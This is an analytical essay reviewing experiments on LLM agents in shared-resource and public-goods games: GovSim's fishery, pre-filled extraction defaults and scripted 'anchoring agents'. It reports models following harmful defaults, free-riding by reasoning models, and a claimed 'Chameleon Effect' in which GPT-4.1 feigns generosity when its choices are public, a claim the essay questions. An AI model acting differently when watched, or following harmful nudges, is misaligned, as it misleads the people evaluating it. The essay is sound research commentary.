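A single GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch after talking with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, and the lake survived. In the conversation that Curvo and colleagues print, a DeepSeek-V3 agent called John warns that "if we all start increasing our catches" the lake may not recover, and suggests 10 tons each. Luke, the GPT-4o-mini agent, agrees to 10 tons if the others do the same. Like the GovSim line, John's message contains both a universalization argument and the correct figure, so there is no way to tell which led Luke to agree.

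The results for GPT-4-turbo are harder to explain. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never collapsed the lake, and Curvo and colleagues describe the stronger agents as cutting their catches when necessary to sustain it. Yet when a group included one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake collapsed every time.

A rigid 10-ton rule would explain this. The first harvest takes 60 tons and leaves 40, which double to 80. If all five agents then take 10 tons each, they leave 30, which double to 60. Another month at 10 tons each leaves 10, which double to 20, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month. The observed average of 3.7 months is close to this. DeepSeek-V3's groups averaged about 8 tons per agent a month over the year, so they must have taken less than 10 tons per agent while the lake was low.

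If this is right, the number in an anchoring prompt has to change with the size of the resource. A limit recalculated from the current stock would have been 8 tons in the second month. An agent that only remembers "10 tons each" from an earlier conversation has a limit that was correct for a full lake but is now too high.

### Taking the sentence apart

Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) examined which part of the line caused its effect. Their *Reproducibility Study* used recent small open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and a distilled version is a smaller model trained on its output. The line helped again, but most of the improvement came from the numerical instructions rather than universalization.

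In a follow-up test of a broader set of social reasoning prompts, those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The weakness of moral prompts therefore doesn't seem to be limited to universalization.

However, a stated number should help small models most, because they are the most likely to get the arithmetic wrong. "Most of the improvement" also means that the principle could still account for some of it. Size isn't the only factor, either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, reached a sustainable equilibrium, whereas the original study had found that only the largest models could do this without help.

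A year earlier, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) compared universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied the constraint.

They also tested a prompt based on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Somebody who might turn out to be poor has a selfish reason to care about the poor. The thought experiment is an odd fit for GovSim because all five fishermen have the same rights and share the same lake. An agent that forgot which fisherman it was would have no privilege to give up, and it would still have to work out how many fish the group could take.

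The two sets of findings are consistent if the number substitutes for a calculation. It should then help models that can't do the calculation, or that can but don't apply it to their own harvest, and add little for models that do it unprompted, such as DeepSeek-V3 in the fishery. GPT-4o is in between, since its groups survived without the line but caught much less than the lake could support.

### A 2026 model without the line

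The most useful evidence on models newer than these comes from Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), whose *Theory of Scene* compares ways of prompting agents that cannot communicate. They removed the monthly discussion from GovSim. They also left out the universalization line because they thought it would supply reasoning that agents were supposed to produce themselves. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from February 2026, with its thinking mode switched off, and ran 50 games with each type of prompt in each version of GovSim.

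Their survival measure is the average percentage of the twelve rounds that the resource lasted, so a collapse in the first round counts as 8.3 percent.

| Prompt | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| Classic Theory of Mind | 63.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| ProAgent | 29.2 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

ReAct, the plainest of these prompts and the closest to an ordinary baseline, has the agent reason about what it can see and take the action that seems most useful. Its groups lasted 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 on the pasture and 1.4 on the river. A newer model is therefore not automatically safe without the line, and the story around the numbers still strongly affects how long a group lasts.

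Yuan and colleagues traced the failures to a specific mistake. Many ReAct agents worked out that half the resource could regrow to full capacity, and then asked for that half themselves. This is correct for someone fishing alone, but when five agents share a full lake, two requests for 50 tons each can empty it. The mistake doesn't shrink as the group grows, because the agents never divide by the number of users.

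GPT-4o-mini appears to have made the opposite error in Curvo and colleagues' fishery, where its agents divided the stock by five but did not leave half of it. Giving an agent its own share of the limit, 10 tons, corrects both errors. Giving it the group's limit, 50 tons, would correct GPT-4o-mini's error but might reinforce the mistake of an agent that would already take 50 tons for itself. A prompt's success could therefore depend on whether it gives the group's limit or the individual's share.

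The Theory of Scene prompt did far better than ReAct, although it contains no figure for the lake. It instructs agents to check whether they share a resource and whether what one takes is lost to the others, and if so, to divide the resource into shares. Across the three versions, average survival rose from 26.5 to 85.2 percent of the rounds.

The prompt complicates the choice between a number and a moral principle because it is a procedure that directs agents to the step they had been leaving out. Abstract ethical prompts may do badly because they don't identify that step, rather than because agents need to be told the answer.

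A procedure is less reliable than a number, though, because the agents have to follow it correctly every month. When Yuan and colleagues extended the game to 120 rounds, half of the Theory of Scene runs on the pasture had collapsed by round 12, and half of those on the river by round 28. The agents usually took almost exactly the sustainable half. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole resource among themselves and destroyed it. If the chance $q$ of such a round is constant, the pasture result implies

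$$(1-q)^{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad q \approx 0.056$$

The same calculation for the river gives about 2.4 percent. Even a group that gets the division right about 95 percent of the time will probably lose its pasture within about a year. If every prompt included a correct limit, the agents would not have to redo the calculation.

So some newer models still need the line or something that has the same effect. It is unclear how far this applies to the best current models. Yuan and colleagues used a small model with its thinking mode off, and neither they nor the three replication teams ran the strongest models of late 2026 in GovSim.

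### Why reasoning can help a fishery and hurt a public pool

Switching off the thinking mode probably affects the results. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size, but used more compute. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports a related fishery experiment in which groups that wrote their own rules lost their advantage when fish became too scarce to feed all five agents. Extended reasoning partly made up for the loss.

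*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Yuxuan Li and Shirado, 2025) found instead that reasoning made models less cooperative. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single round of a public goods game in groups of four, in some conditions prompting it to reason step by step or reflect on its answer. They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, such as GPT-4o with o1 and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. Van Erven and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 in GovSim, so different models alone don't explain the disagreement.

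The obvious explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at pursuing its own payoff, and the two games reward different behaviour. In a single-round public goods game, a selfish player who reasons carefully will keep everything. In GovSim, an agent that joins the others in emptying the lake gets about 20 tons, compared with 120 over a year of restraint, so reasoning should make even a selfish agent more careful.

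This explanation needs a qualification, because an agent can also gain by cheating slightly in GovSim. If one agent takes 11 tons from a full lake while the others take 10, the lake will hold 98 tons the next month instead of 100. The group can refill it by catching two tons less that month. If the agents share this reduction equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, so the cheater is still 0.6 tons ahead. An agent that calculated perfectly would stop at 10 only if it expected the others to retaliate or to let the lake decline. Reasoning probably helps in GovSim because the usual errors are much bigger than one ton, and an agent that asks for 20 or 50 tons hurts itself as well as the others.

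The many rounds in GovSim do not seem enough to explain why reasoning models cooperate there. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested models in a repeated public goods game where players could also join an institution that let them reward and punish one another. Repetition and the institution both give a selfish player some reason to contribute, but free-riding was widespread among reasoning models, while it stayed below 1 percent in groups of traditional models. Reasoning models that joined the institution often failed to keep enforcement stable.

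Repetition alone is therefore not enough. A more plausible difference is what happens if the other players don't react. A free-rider in the public goods game keeps collecting from the pool as long as the others contribute. An agent that takes most of the fish loses its future catches even if the others do nothing, because the fish are gone.

Thinking about the other players can also backfire in GovSim itself. The ProAgent prompt, which has agents infer what the others intend and plan around it, did worse than ReAct in all three versions. On the river, its groups collapsed in the first round of every game. According to Yuan and colleagues, agents that predicted heavy harvesting used this as a reason to harvest first. But the classic Theory of Mind prompt, which also relies on prediction, did better than ReAct in the fishery, though not on the pasture.

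A cleaner test would have one model fish the same lake for either one month or twelve, with reasoning on in some runs and off in others. If the explanation is right, reasoning should increase catches in the one-month game and reduce them in the twelve-month game. None of these experiments included that comparison.

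## A pre-filled extraction figure: the default experiments of 2026

The limit that GovSim's agents read was always correct, so following it was always good for the group. In experiments published in October 2026, Montero-Porras and colleagues tested both good and bad figures. They pre-filled the amount a model would take from a shared resource, told the model it could change this default, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer with that amount. Some defaults would bring a group close to its highest possible income, while others would leave it with nothing or worse.

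The models often followed both kinds. How closely they did so varied with the model, the game and the sentence that introduced the default.

### Four players and thirty tokens

In the common-pool game, the model is one of four players who take tokens from a shared resource. It chooses a whole number from 0 to 30, once, without knowing what the others choose. If the group takes $X$ tokens in total, its return is

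$$R(X) = 2.3X - 0.025X^2$$

and each player gets a share in proportion to the tokens they took. A player who takes $x$ tokens therefore earns $x(2.3 - 0.025X)$, so every token taken makes all the others worth less.

The return peaks at $X = 46$, so the social optimum is 11.5 tokens each. If the other three players take $Y$ tokens between them, a selfish player earns the most by taking $46 - Y/2$. When all four do this, they reach the Nash equilibrium of 18.4 tokens each. Instead of the formula, the prompt has a table of the group's returns for totals of 20, 40 and so on up to 120, with losses at 100 and 120.

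The six defaults were 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30. The next table shows what each player would earn if all four followed the default, and what a selfish player should take if the other three followed it.

| Default | Each player earns if all four follow it | Best reply if the other three follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 11 | 13.2 | 29 or 30 |
| 18 | 9.0 | 19 |
| 23 | 0 | 11 or 12 |
| 26 | −7.8 | 7 |
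| 30 | −21.0 | 1 |

A default can make a big difference even if not everyone follows it. Suppose four players would each take 18 tokens without a default, and each has a 70 percent chance of switching to a default if there is one. With a default of 11, their average earnings would rise from 9.0 to 12.7. With a default of 26, they would each lose 1.8 on average.

The last column shows that following a high default is hard to explain as good strategy. Agents aren't told whether the others see the same number, but one might still treat the default as a hint about what the others will take. If it therefore expects them to take 26 each, it should take only 7.

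Montero-Porras and colleagues call 26 "indefensible" because none of the game's benchmarks recommends it. That is slightly too strong, since 26 is the best reply when the other three players take 40 tokens in total. But this wouldn't explain why a model chooses 26 more often when someone has already filled it in.

### Measuring the pull

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one. Montero-Porras and colleagues used these probabilities directly, so a single call showed how likely each answer was. (Some models write 23 as a 2 followed by a 3, in which case the researchers multiplied the two probabilities.) Their main measure is net pull, the probability that a default adds to its own value:

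$$\text{net pull}(d) = P(d \mid \text{default } d) - P(d \mid \text{no default})$$

If a model answers 26 with probability 0.02 without a default and 0.62 with 26 pre-filled, the net pull is 0.60. A value near 1 means that pre-filling a number moved almost all of the probability to that number, and a negative value means that pre-filling it made the model less likely to choose it.

The method limited which models and results the experiment could include. The seven models were GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because they could not get token probabilities for those models. They saw only the five most likely options for each token, and excluded a result if the probabilities of the valid answers among these added up to less than 90 percent. This mostly removes cases in which a model is uncertain. *Localizing Anchoring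 Pathways in Language Models* summarizes research suggesting that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, so the excluded cases may include some of the strongest effects.

The models were also given no goal. GovSim's fishermen were told to optimize their long-term income, but these models were told that they were participants in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice they most preferred, without explaining it. A model with no preference between 14 and 26 has little reason to change a pre-filled number.

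A second game tested whether defaults also affect how much players give. Four players start with 50 units each and can contribute up to 30. According to the prompt, they keep everything in their private accounts if the group contributes at least 60, and only a tenth otherwise. Assuming that contributions leave the private account, four players who give 15 each end up with 35 units each. If nobody gives anything they end up with 5, and if everyone gives 30 they end up with 20. (The main text of the paper describes the rules differently, with players getting their contributions back if they reach the threshold.)

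This threshold game is a different kind of problem from the common-pool game. If the other three players give 15 each, a selfish player should also give 15, because the group would otherwise miss the threshold. A default of 15 therefore coordinates the players on an outcome they would all want anyway, whereas each player who follows the default of 11 in the common-pool game gives up income.

### Four ways to present the same number

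Every default began with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26," followed by one of four sentences, each of which left the model free to choose another number. The table gives the net pull for each sentence, averaged over models and default values. D is the pre-filled number.

| Wording | Sentence | Common-pool game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "This value is pre-selected for you", then permission to change it | 0.529 | 0.412 |
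| Explicit | "The value D has been pre-filled", then permission to keep it or pick a different one | 0.703 | 0.433 |
| Permissive | "A value of D is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.415 | 0.149 |
| Instructive | "The system suggests D; choose your preferred number." | 0.699 | 0.321 |

The permissive sentence had the lowest average in both games. Compared with the neutral sentence, the instructive one increased the pull in the common-pool game but reduced it in the threshold game, so calling a number the system's suggestion doesn't reliably make models follow it.

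It is hard to tell which words matter. Only the explicit sentence mentions keeping the value, and only the neutral one doesn't repeat the number. That omission might explain why the neutral sentence has a weaker pull than two of the others in the common-pool game, but the permissive sentence repeats the number and has the weakest pull of all. Montero-Porras and colleagues did not design the sentences to isolate a single cause, and they say they did not predict the size or direction of the effects.

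In the common-pool game, each of the six defaults had its lowest average pull with the permissive sentence, which weakened cooperative defaults as much as harmful ones. A developer could use this kind of wording to guard against bad defaults, but would also lose much of the benefit of good ones.

Even this protection doesn't work for every model. For GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, the average net pull in the common-pool game was 0.43 with the neutral sentence and 0.74 with the permissive one. The neutral average covers fewer defaults because of missing data, but individual defaults showed the same increase. When the default was 26, the permissive sentence raised the probability that nano would answer 26 from 0.33 to 0.71. For the full-size GPT-5.4, that probability rose from 0.27 to 0.50.

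### Whether the wording matters more than the model

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that how strongly a default influences a model depends mainly on the wording, "not the identity of the model". Their best evidence is that some models almost reverse their behaviour after a small rewording. The table shows each model's raw probability of answering 26 when 26 was the default, without the baseline subtracted.

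| Model | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.90 | 0.99 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Qwen3.5-9B fits their claim well, since it follows the default with two of the sentences and never with the permissive one. But with every sentence, GPT-5.1 follows the default and Llama 3.3 rejects it, so the wording makes almost no difference for them.

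Neither model behaves this way with every default, though. When the default is 18, Llama 3.3 answers 18 with a probability of at least 0.99 for three of the sentences and 0.00 for the permissive one. For GPT-5.1, the permissive sentence lowers the probability of answering 18 to 0.22. Llama 3.3 may reject 26 because the number seems unreasonable, which would mean that the default's consequences have some effect on its answer. GPT-5.1 seems to do the opposite, since it keeps the harmful default but often changes the more reasonable one when given the permissive sentence.

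The averages don't support the general claim either. In the common-pool game, a model's average net pull across the four sentences ranges from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4. The averages for the four sentences are closer together, from 0.415 to 0.703. Comparing ranges tends to slightly understate the effect of wording, because there are seven models and only four sentences. It is better to take the average for each pairing of a model with a sentence and calculate how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the sentence.

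| Share of the variation in net pull | Common-pool game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 38% | 61% |
| Differences between wordings | 33% | 11% |
| Particular combinations of the two | 29% | 28% |

The model and the wording therefore matter about equally in the common-pool game, but the model matters much more than the wording in the threshold game. There, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly respond to any default, whichever sentence introduces it. Gemma 4's average net pull is 0.00 with each of the four sentences, although it is one of the most easily influenced models in the common-pool game.

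Their narrower warning still holds, because more than a quarter of the variation in both games comes from particular combinations. A test with one sentence is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will respond to another. Four sentences are also a small sample of the ways to present a number. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 versions of a simpler anchoring test, varying the model, the persona, the distance of the anchor and how the anchor was delivered, among other things, to show how such choices can change researchers' conclusions about whether models anchor at all.

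### Fewer options and a model's own favourite

When Montero-Porras and colleagues also limited the answers to 0, 15 and 30, the pre-filled figure had a weaker effect in both games. They suggest that with only three options, each seems more justified from the start, so the model has less reason to change its answer.

Part of the drop probably comes from how net pull is calculated. Net pull can't exceed one minus the default option's baseline probability. If each option serves as the default in turn, the average baseline probability is 1/31 with 31 options and 1/3 with three. The largest possible average pull therefore falls from 0.97 to 0.67, regardless of how the model behaves. A default may have less influence on a menu with fewer options, but this measure exaggerates the difference.

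The same ceiling affects the comparison between defaults that matched a model's favourite and defaults that didn't. With the neutral sentence and all 31 options, the average net pull in the common-pool game was 0.25 for defaults that matched and 0.58 for those that differed. A default that matches a strong favourite can't add much, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

The researchers chose these "favourites" only from the numbers they had tested as defaults, so some were not the model's most common answer. For example, they identified 30 as GPT-5.4's favourite in the common-pool game. A default of 30 raised the probability of that answer by 0.95, so the model can't have given it more than 5 percent of the time without the default. Its most common answer must have been a number that was not among the six tested.

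### The same defaults with people

The common-pool game comes from an earlier experiment with people. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, had 412 participants play ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoff formula and a minimum of one token. The default was 11 in one treatment and 23 in another, and the control groups had none. Participants saw the default for the first five rounds and then had to choose a number without it. The resource recovered fully after each round, so taking too much never reduced what was available later.

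| Average tokens taken | No default | Default of 11 | Default of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| Rounds 1–5 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| Rounds 6–10 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.9 |

The cooperative default made a clear difference for only two or three rounds, and its effect faded while the default was still on the screen. The exploitative default kept extraction higher until it disappeared from the screen after the fifth round. From then on, the three treatments did not differ significantly.

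The payoffs help explain the asymmetry. If your three companions take 11 tokens each, you can earn 21.75 instead of 13.2 by taking 30, so players with the cooperative default have a strong incentive to take more in every round. Groups with the exploitative default took 18.8 tokens each, which is close to the Nash equilibrium, so no player had much to gain by changing alone. But if everyone had taken the average amount in the first five rounds, each player would have earned about 7.9 per round, compared with 11.3 in the control groups.

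The defaults also had some effect on people who seemed likely to resist them. A test before the game measured how much participants cared about other people's payoffs. The more cooperative ones took more than their counterparts in the control groups when the default was 23, and the more selfish ones took less for about three rounds when it was 11.

Defaults can have longer-lasting effects in other games. Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, used default numbers that described either a free-rider or someone who matches what others contribute. Most participants didn't adopt the numbers, but the defaults still influenced their strategies. In a later public goods game without defaults, those who had seen the free-rider version cooperated less than those who had seen the matching version. Participants may have learned something about how to play from the defaults, even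 though they rejected the numbers.

To compare models with people, Montero-Porras and colleagues calculated how far the average first-round choice moved towards the default, as a percentage of the distance to it. With the default of 11, people moved 44 percent of the way and models 110 percent, so the models ended up slightly below the default on average. With the default of 23, people moved 63 percent and models 59 percent. The models thus responded more strongly than people to the cooperative default and about equally to the exploitative one. The model percentages are averages over seven very different systems, and a model that was already close to the default can have a very large percentage.

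The experiment can't show whether the cooperative default would fade for models as it did for people, because each model made only one decision. In a repeated game, an agent would read the default again every round, next to a growing record of what everyone had taken. The default might keep its full effect, since the model would have no memory of seeing it before. Or a few rounds of the others taking 25 tokens might override it.

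### What more reasoning might change

People may keep a default partly because changing it takes effort. In the human experiment, participants had to click a button and choose from a menu. A model needs no more effort to write 11 than 26, so something else must explain its behaviour. The model might be anchoring on the default or treating it as an instruction. It might also be copying the number, because the prompt ends with a line about a number and the answer must be a number. Montero-Porras and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. They turned reasoning off in the GPT models and told all seven models to answer without an explanation, so no written reasoning shows how the models reached their answers.

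Turning off reasoning may also have strengthened the pre-filled figure's influence. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people in a game about choosing a basket of prizes. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that influences a choice without removing any of them. The prizes are hidden, and players lose two points for each one they reveal. In some rounds, they can accept a default basket at the start.

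People chose the basket 88 percent of the time when it was the default, compared with 51 percent when there was no default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models accepted the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

Accepting the default was usually sensible, because the experimenters had chosen it with a simple rule that tends to find good baskets. Almost all the models earned between 175 and 179 points with the default, about the same as people, so their scores didn't show that some accepted it automatically. That became clear when the experimenters suggested a random basket instead, because many models still accepted it more often than people did, and most earned less. Similarly, agents that each take 11 tokens after reading a default of 11 could look cooperative when they are only accepting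 the default, and this would not be visible until the number changed.

Cherep and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 percent of the time. The rate fell as reasoning increased, and at the medium setting it was below the human rate. The low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and the medium setting more than 100 times as much. An operator who runs agents as cheaply as possible may therefore get the agents that are easiest to influence. Nobody shared the prizes in this game, so it doesn't show whether agents that reason more would also protect a common resource from a bad default.

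*The Long Road to the Same Answer* makes it less certain that reasoning would solve the problem, because it found that longer deliberation did not reduce anchoring. One of the models it tested, GPT-5.1, was also used in the default experiments. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning whether the researchers allowed it 1,024 or 8,192, so its results are weak evidence about extended reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen reasoning model averaged more than 1,000 tokens per answer, and neither became reliably less biased across the study's six biases as it reasoned more. The study used managerial decisions instead of games, and only five of its 30 scenarios involved anchoring.

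Reasoning may also weaken some kinds of influence and strengthen others. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated online grocery store, using six models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning either off or set to high. More reasoning made agents less likely to follow defaults, mainly in each company's larger model, but more responsive to social influence, mainly in the smaller ones. An agent that thinks longer might therefore pay less attention to a pre-filled number and more to what it believes others are doing.

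## Companions that always contribute everything: the anchoring agents experiment

Hu and colleagues tested anchoring by example instead of by number. They used scripted players, called anchoring agents, that give everything they have in every round of a public goods game. The language model agents tended to contribute less and less without these players, but the decline stopped when one or two were in the group. The researchers then moved the language model agents to a new game with strangers, where having had these companions made no significant difference overall.

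Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents followed a cooperative norm without adopting it, and that generous companions made them more inclined to free-ride. The end of the decline is plausible and has a simple explanation. The evidence for their claims about the agents' morals is much weaker.

### Ten players and a pool that triples

Ten players start with 10 tokens each and play ten rounds. In every round, each player decides what share of their wealth to put into a common pool. The program triples the pool, divides it equally among all ten players, and carries everyone's wealth forward. A player with wealth $W_i$ who contributes the share $c_i$ ends the round with

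$$\pi_i = W_i(1-c_i) + \frac{3}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} W_j c_j$$

Suppose one player is an anchoring agent and the other nine each contribute half of their tokens in the first round. The pool receives 55 tokens, grows to 165 and pays 16.5 to each player. The nine agents end the round with 21.5 tokens each and the anchoring agent with 16.5. If one of the nine had kept all its tokens, it would have ended with 25. If the anchoring agent had also given only half, each player would have received 15 from the pool, so its extra contribution gives every companion 1.5 more tokens even if nobody changes their behaviour.

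Unlike a fishery, this pool can't run out. If nobody contributes, everyone still has their 10 tokens. In the GovSim lake, the nearest equivalent to a companion that always contributes everything would be one that catches nothing. Five agents catching 12 tons each empty that lake in three months, but four would take 48 tons, just under the limit of 50, so the fish would last even if none of the four had learned restraint. Hu and colleagues didn't test a resource that can run out, so their results provide little direct evidence about overuse.

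In the public condition, the prompt lists what each player gave in the previous round, so an agent could notice a companion that always gives 100 percent. In the anonymous condition, the prompt gives only the group's average. If the other nine agents give half, one anchoring agent would change only that figure, from 50 to 55 percent.

The researchers ran the game with GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They varied the number of anchoring agents (zero, one or two) and whether they told the agents in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds or continue indefinitely. The experiment had 36 conditions. They ran three sessions of each, 108 in total, with 972 language model agents. In every round, each agent wrote out its reasoning and predicted the others' average contribution before choosing its own.

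When players carry wealth forward, contributing early can benefit even a selfish agent. A contributed token returns only 0.3 tokens to its giver in the same round, but it also makes the other nine players richer, and they may contribute some of that wealth later. Suppose three rounds remain and the others always contribute half of what they have. A token contributed now returns 0.3 tokens immediately, about 0.4 in the next round and about 0.75 in the last, or about 1.45 in total. A selfish agent should therefore contribute early and stop for the last two rounds, as long as the others don't react to what it does. If everyone is selfish and knows when the game ends, backward induction still leads to no contributions. A large early contribution is therefore poor evidence of altruism, and generous companions give even a selfish agent more reason to contribute.

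### What the anchoring agents changed

Contributions started at about 55 percent of wealth. In Hu and colleagues' regression, the contribution ratio fell by 0.031 per round at baseline. One anchoring agent added 0.029 to this slope, and two added 0.043. Making contributions public added 0.031, about as much as one anchoring agent. The last column of the table assumes that the contribution ratio followed a straight line from 55 percent in the first round.

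| Group | Change per round, in percentage points | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No anchoring agent | −3.1 | 27% |
| One anchoring agent | −0.2 | 53% |
| Two anchoring agents | +1.2 | 66% |
| No anchoring agent, public contributions | 0.0 | 55% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the reference model in this regression, so with the usual coding these slopes describe DeepSeek-V3 in one reference condition, not averages over all three models. GPT-4.1 started 12 percentage points higher, and its contributions fell faster when there were no anchoring agents. Gemini's slope was 0.044 higher. If that is relative to DeepSeek-V3's slope, Gemini's contributions rose by about 1.3 points per round even without an anchoring agent. Hu and colleagues call Gemini the model most responsive to social cues, but it may simply tend to give more as a game goes on.

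Other models do this too. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. People in the same game reduced their contributions, out of a possible 20 tokens, by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, so an anchoring agent would have no decline to prevent in groups of models like these.

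Where contributions do fall, a simple rule can reproduce most of what Hu and colleagues found. Under this rule, each agent contributes 92 percent of the other players' average from the previous round. Without anchoring agents, the rule predicts that contributions fall from 55 percent to 26 percent by round 10, close to the 27 percent in the table. It predicts 56 percent with one anchoring agent and 71 percent with two, compared with 53 and 66 percent in the table. The 92 percent was fitted only to the baseline, and the predictions for one and two anchoring agents use the same value. An anchoring agent may therefore stop the decline just by raising the average the others follow, without making them any more or less cooperative.

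The effect should then depend on how closely a model follows the others. Teo measured this by telling agents what the other players contributed on average. For each additional token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave between 0.12 and 0.23 tokens more, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Anchoring agents should therefore influence the smaller model less. All these figures are below 0.92, though, so the rule only roughly describes how such agents behave.

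### Expectations and the "moral hazard"

To explain the agents' behaviour, Hu and colleagues split each contribution into three parts:

$$c = A + (E - A) + (c - E)$$

$A$ is the average contribution of the other nine players, and $E$ is what the agent expected that average to be. The agent's belief error is $E-A$. Its deviation from its own expectation is $c-E$, where $c$ is the agent's contribution, and Hu and colleagues treat this deviation as a measure of preference. If the others average 60 percent, and an agent expects 55 percent and gives 45 percent, its belief error is −5 percentage points and its deviation is −10 percentage points.

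With two anchoring agents, the regression coefficient was −0.050 for belief error and −0.041 for deviation. Hu and colleagues interpret the first figure as meaning that the agents remained sceptical of their generous companions. They call the second a moral hazard effect, in which a safety net makes agents less willing to cooperate. They say that higher contributions were "masking a deterioration in moral preference".

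However, agents in such a group are almost bound to contribute less than the other players' average. Suppose the eight language model agents contribute an average share $p$. Each of them plays with two anchoring agents that give everything and seven agents that give $p$ on average. The average gap between an agent's contribution and that of its companions is therefore

$$p - \frac{2+7p}{9} = -\frac{2(1-p)}{9}$$

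At $p=0.5$, the gap is about −0.11. Belief error and deviation add up to the gap, so when anchoring agents are present, at least one of the two must be negative on average unless the other agents also contribute everything. Without anchoring agents, the gap is always zero, however little everyone gives. Eight agents that give 90 percent beside two anchoring agents have a gap of −0.02, while ten agents that give nothing have a gap of zero, so the more generous group looks worse by this measure.

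The two reported coefficients add up to −0.091, which is the gap the formula gives for agents that contribute 59 percent. The slopes imply an average contribution of about 60 percent over the ten rounds, for which the formula gives −0.088. The coefficients are regression terms, not simple averages, so the close match could be partly luck. But a gap of this size would appear even if the agents' preferences did not change.

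A simple habit would account for much of how the gap divides between belief error and deviation, though the arithmetic doesn't determine that division. An agent that expects the others to repeat their last average will be too optimistic when contributions are falling and too pessimistic when they are rising. With the reported slopes, its belief error would be about +0.031 at baseline and −0.009 with two anchoring agents. The difference of −0.040 is most of the −0.050 that Hu and colleagues attribute to scepticism.

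The rest of the gap then shows up as deviation. This could be free-riding, but an agent that keeps contributing 59 percent while its companions become more generous gets the same negative score as one that cuts back. The case for moral hazard would be convincing only if agents gave less than they would have without the anchoring agents, and they generally gave more.

Hu and colleagues report one exception. When contributions were public and there were two anchoring agents, GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected the others to. They call this a "Chameleon Effect", in which the model feigns generosity under scrutiny. But the two parts of the gap still have to add up to zero or less, so on average GPT-4.1 could contribute more than it expected from the others only if it underestimated them by at least as much. This measure therefore can't distinguish unusual generosity from unusual pessimism.

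### The eleventh round

After the tenth round, each agent played a single-round transfer test with "9 new strangers", none of them anchoring agents, and could invest up to 10 tokens. The prompt included the agent's final summary of its beliefs but no record of earlier contributions.

The number of anchoring agents in the earlier game had no significant main effect on what agents invested. The model the agents ran on mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 invested about 4.1 tokens on average, Gemini remained highly generous, and GPT-4.1 invested very little. Hu and colleagues' statement in their abstract that most agents reverted to self-interest does not describe Gemini's behaviour well, or DeepSeek-V3's average investment of 41 percent.

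The test is still valuable, because neither Piatti and colleagues nor Montero-Porras and colleagues checked whether a model's cooperation outlasted whatever had produced it. Hu and colleagues did, and found no general sign that it lasted. They suggest that anchoring agents work as demonstrations in the prompt and lose their influence when the prompt no longer contains them, which fits what is known about how language models use examples. Agents that cooperated in one group may therefore not cooperate in a new one.

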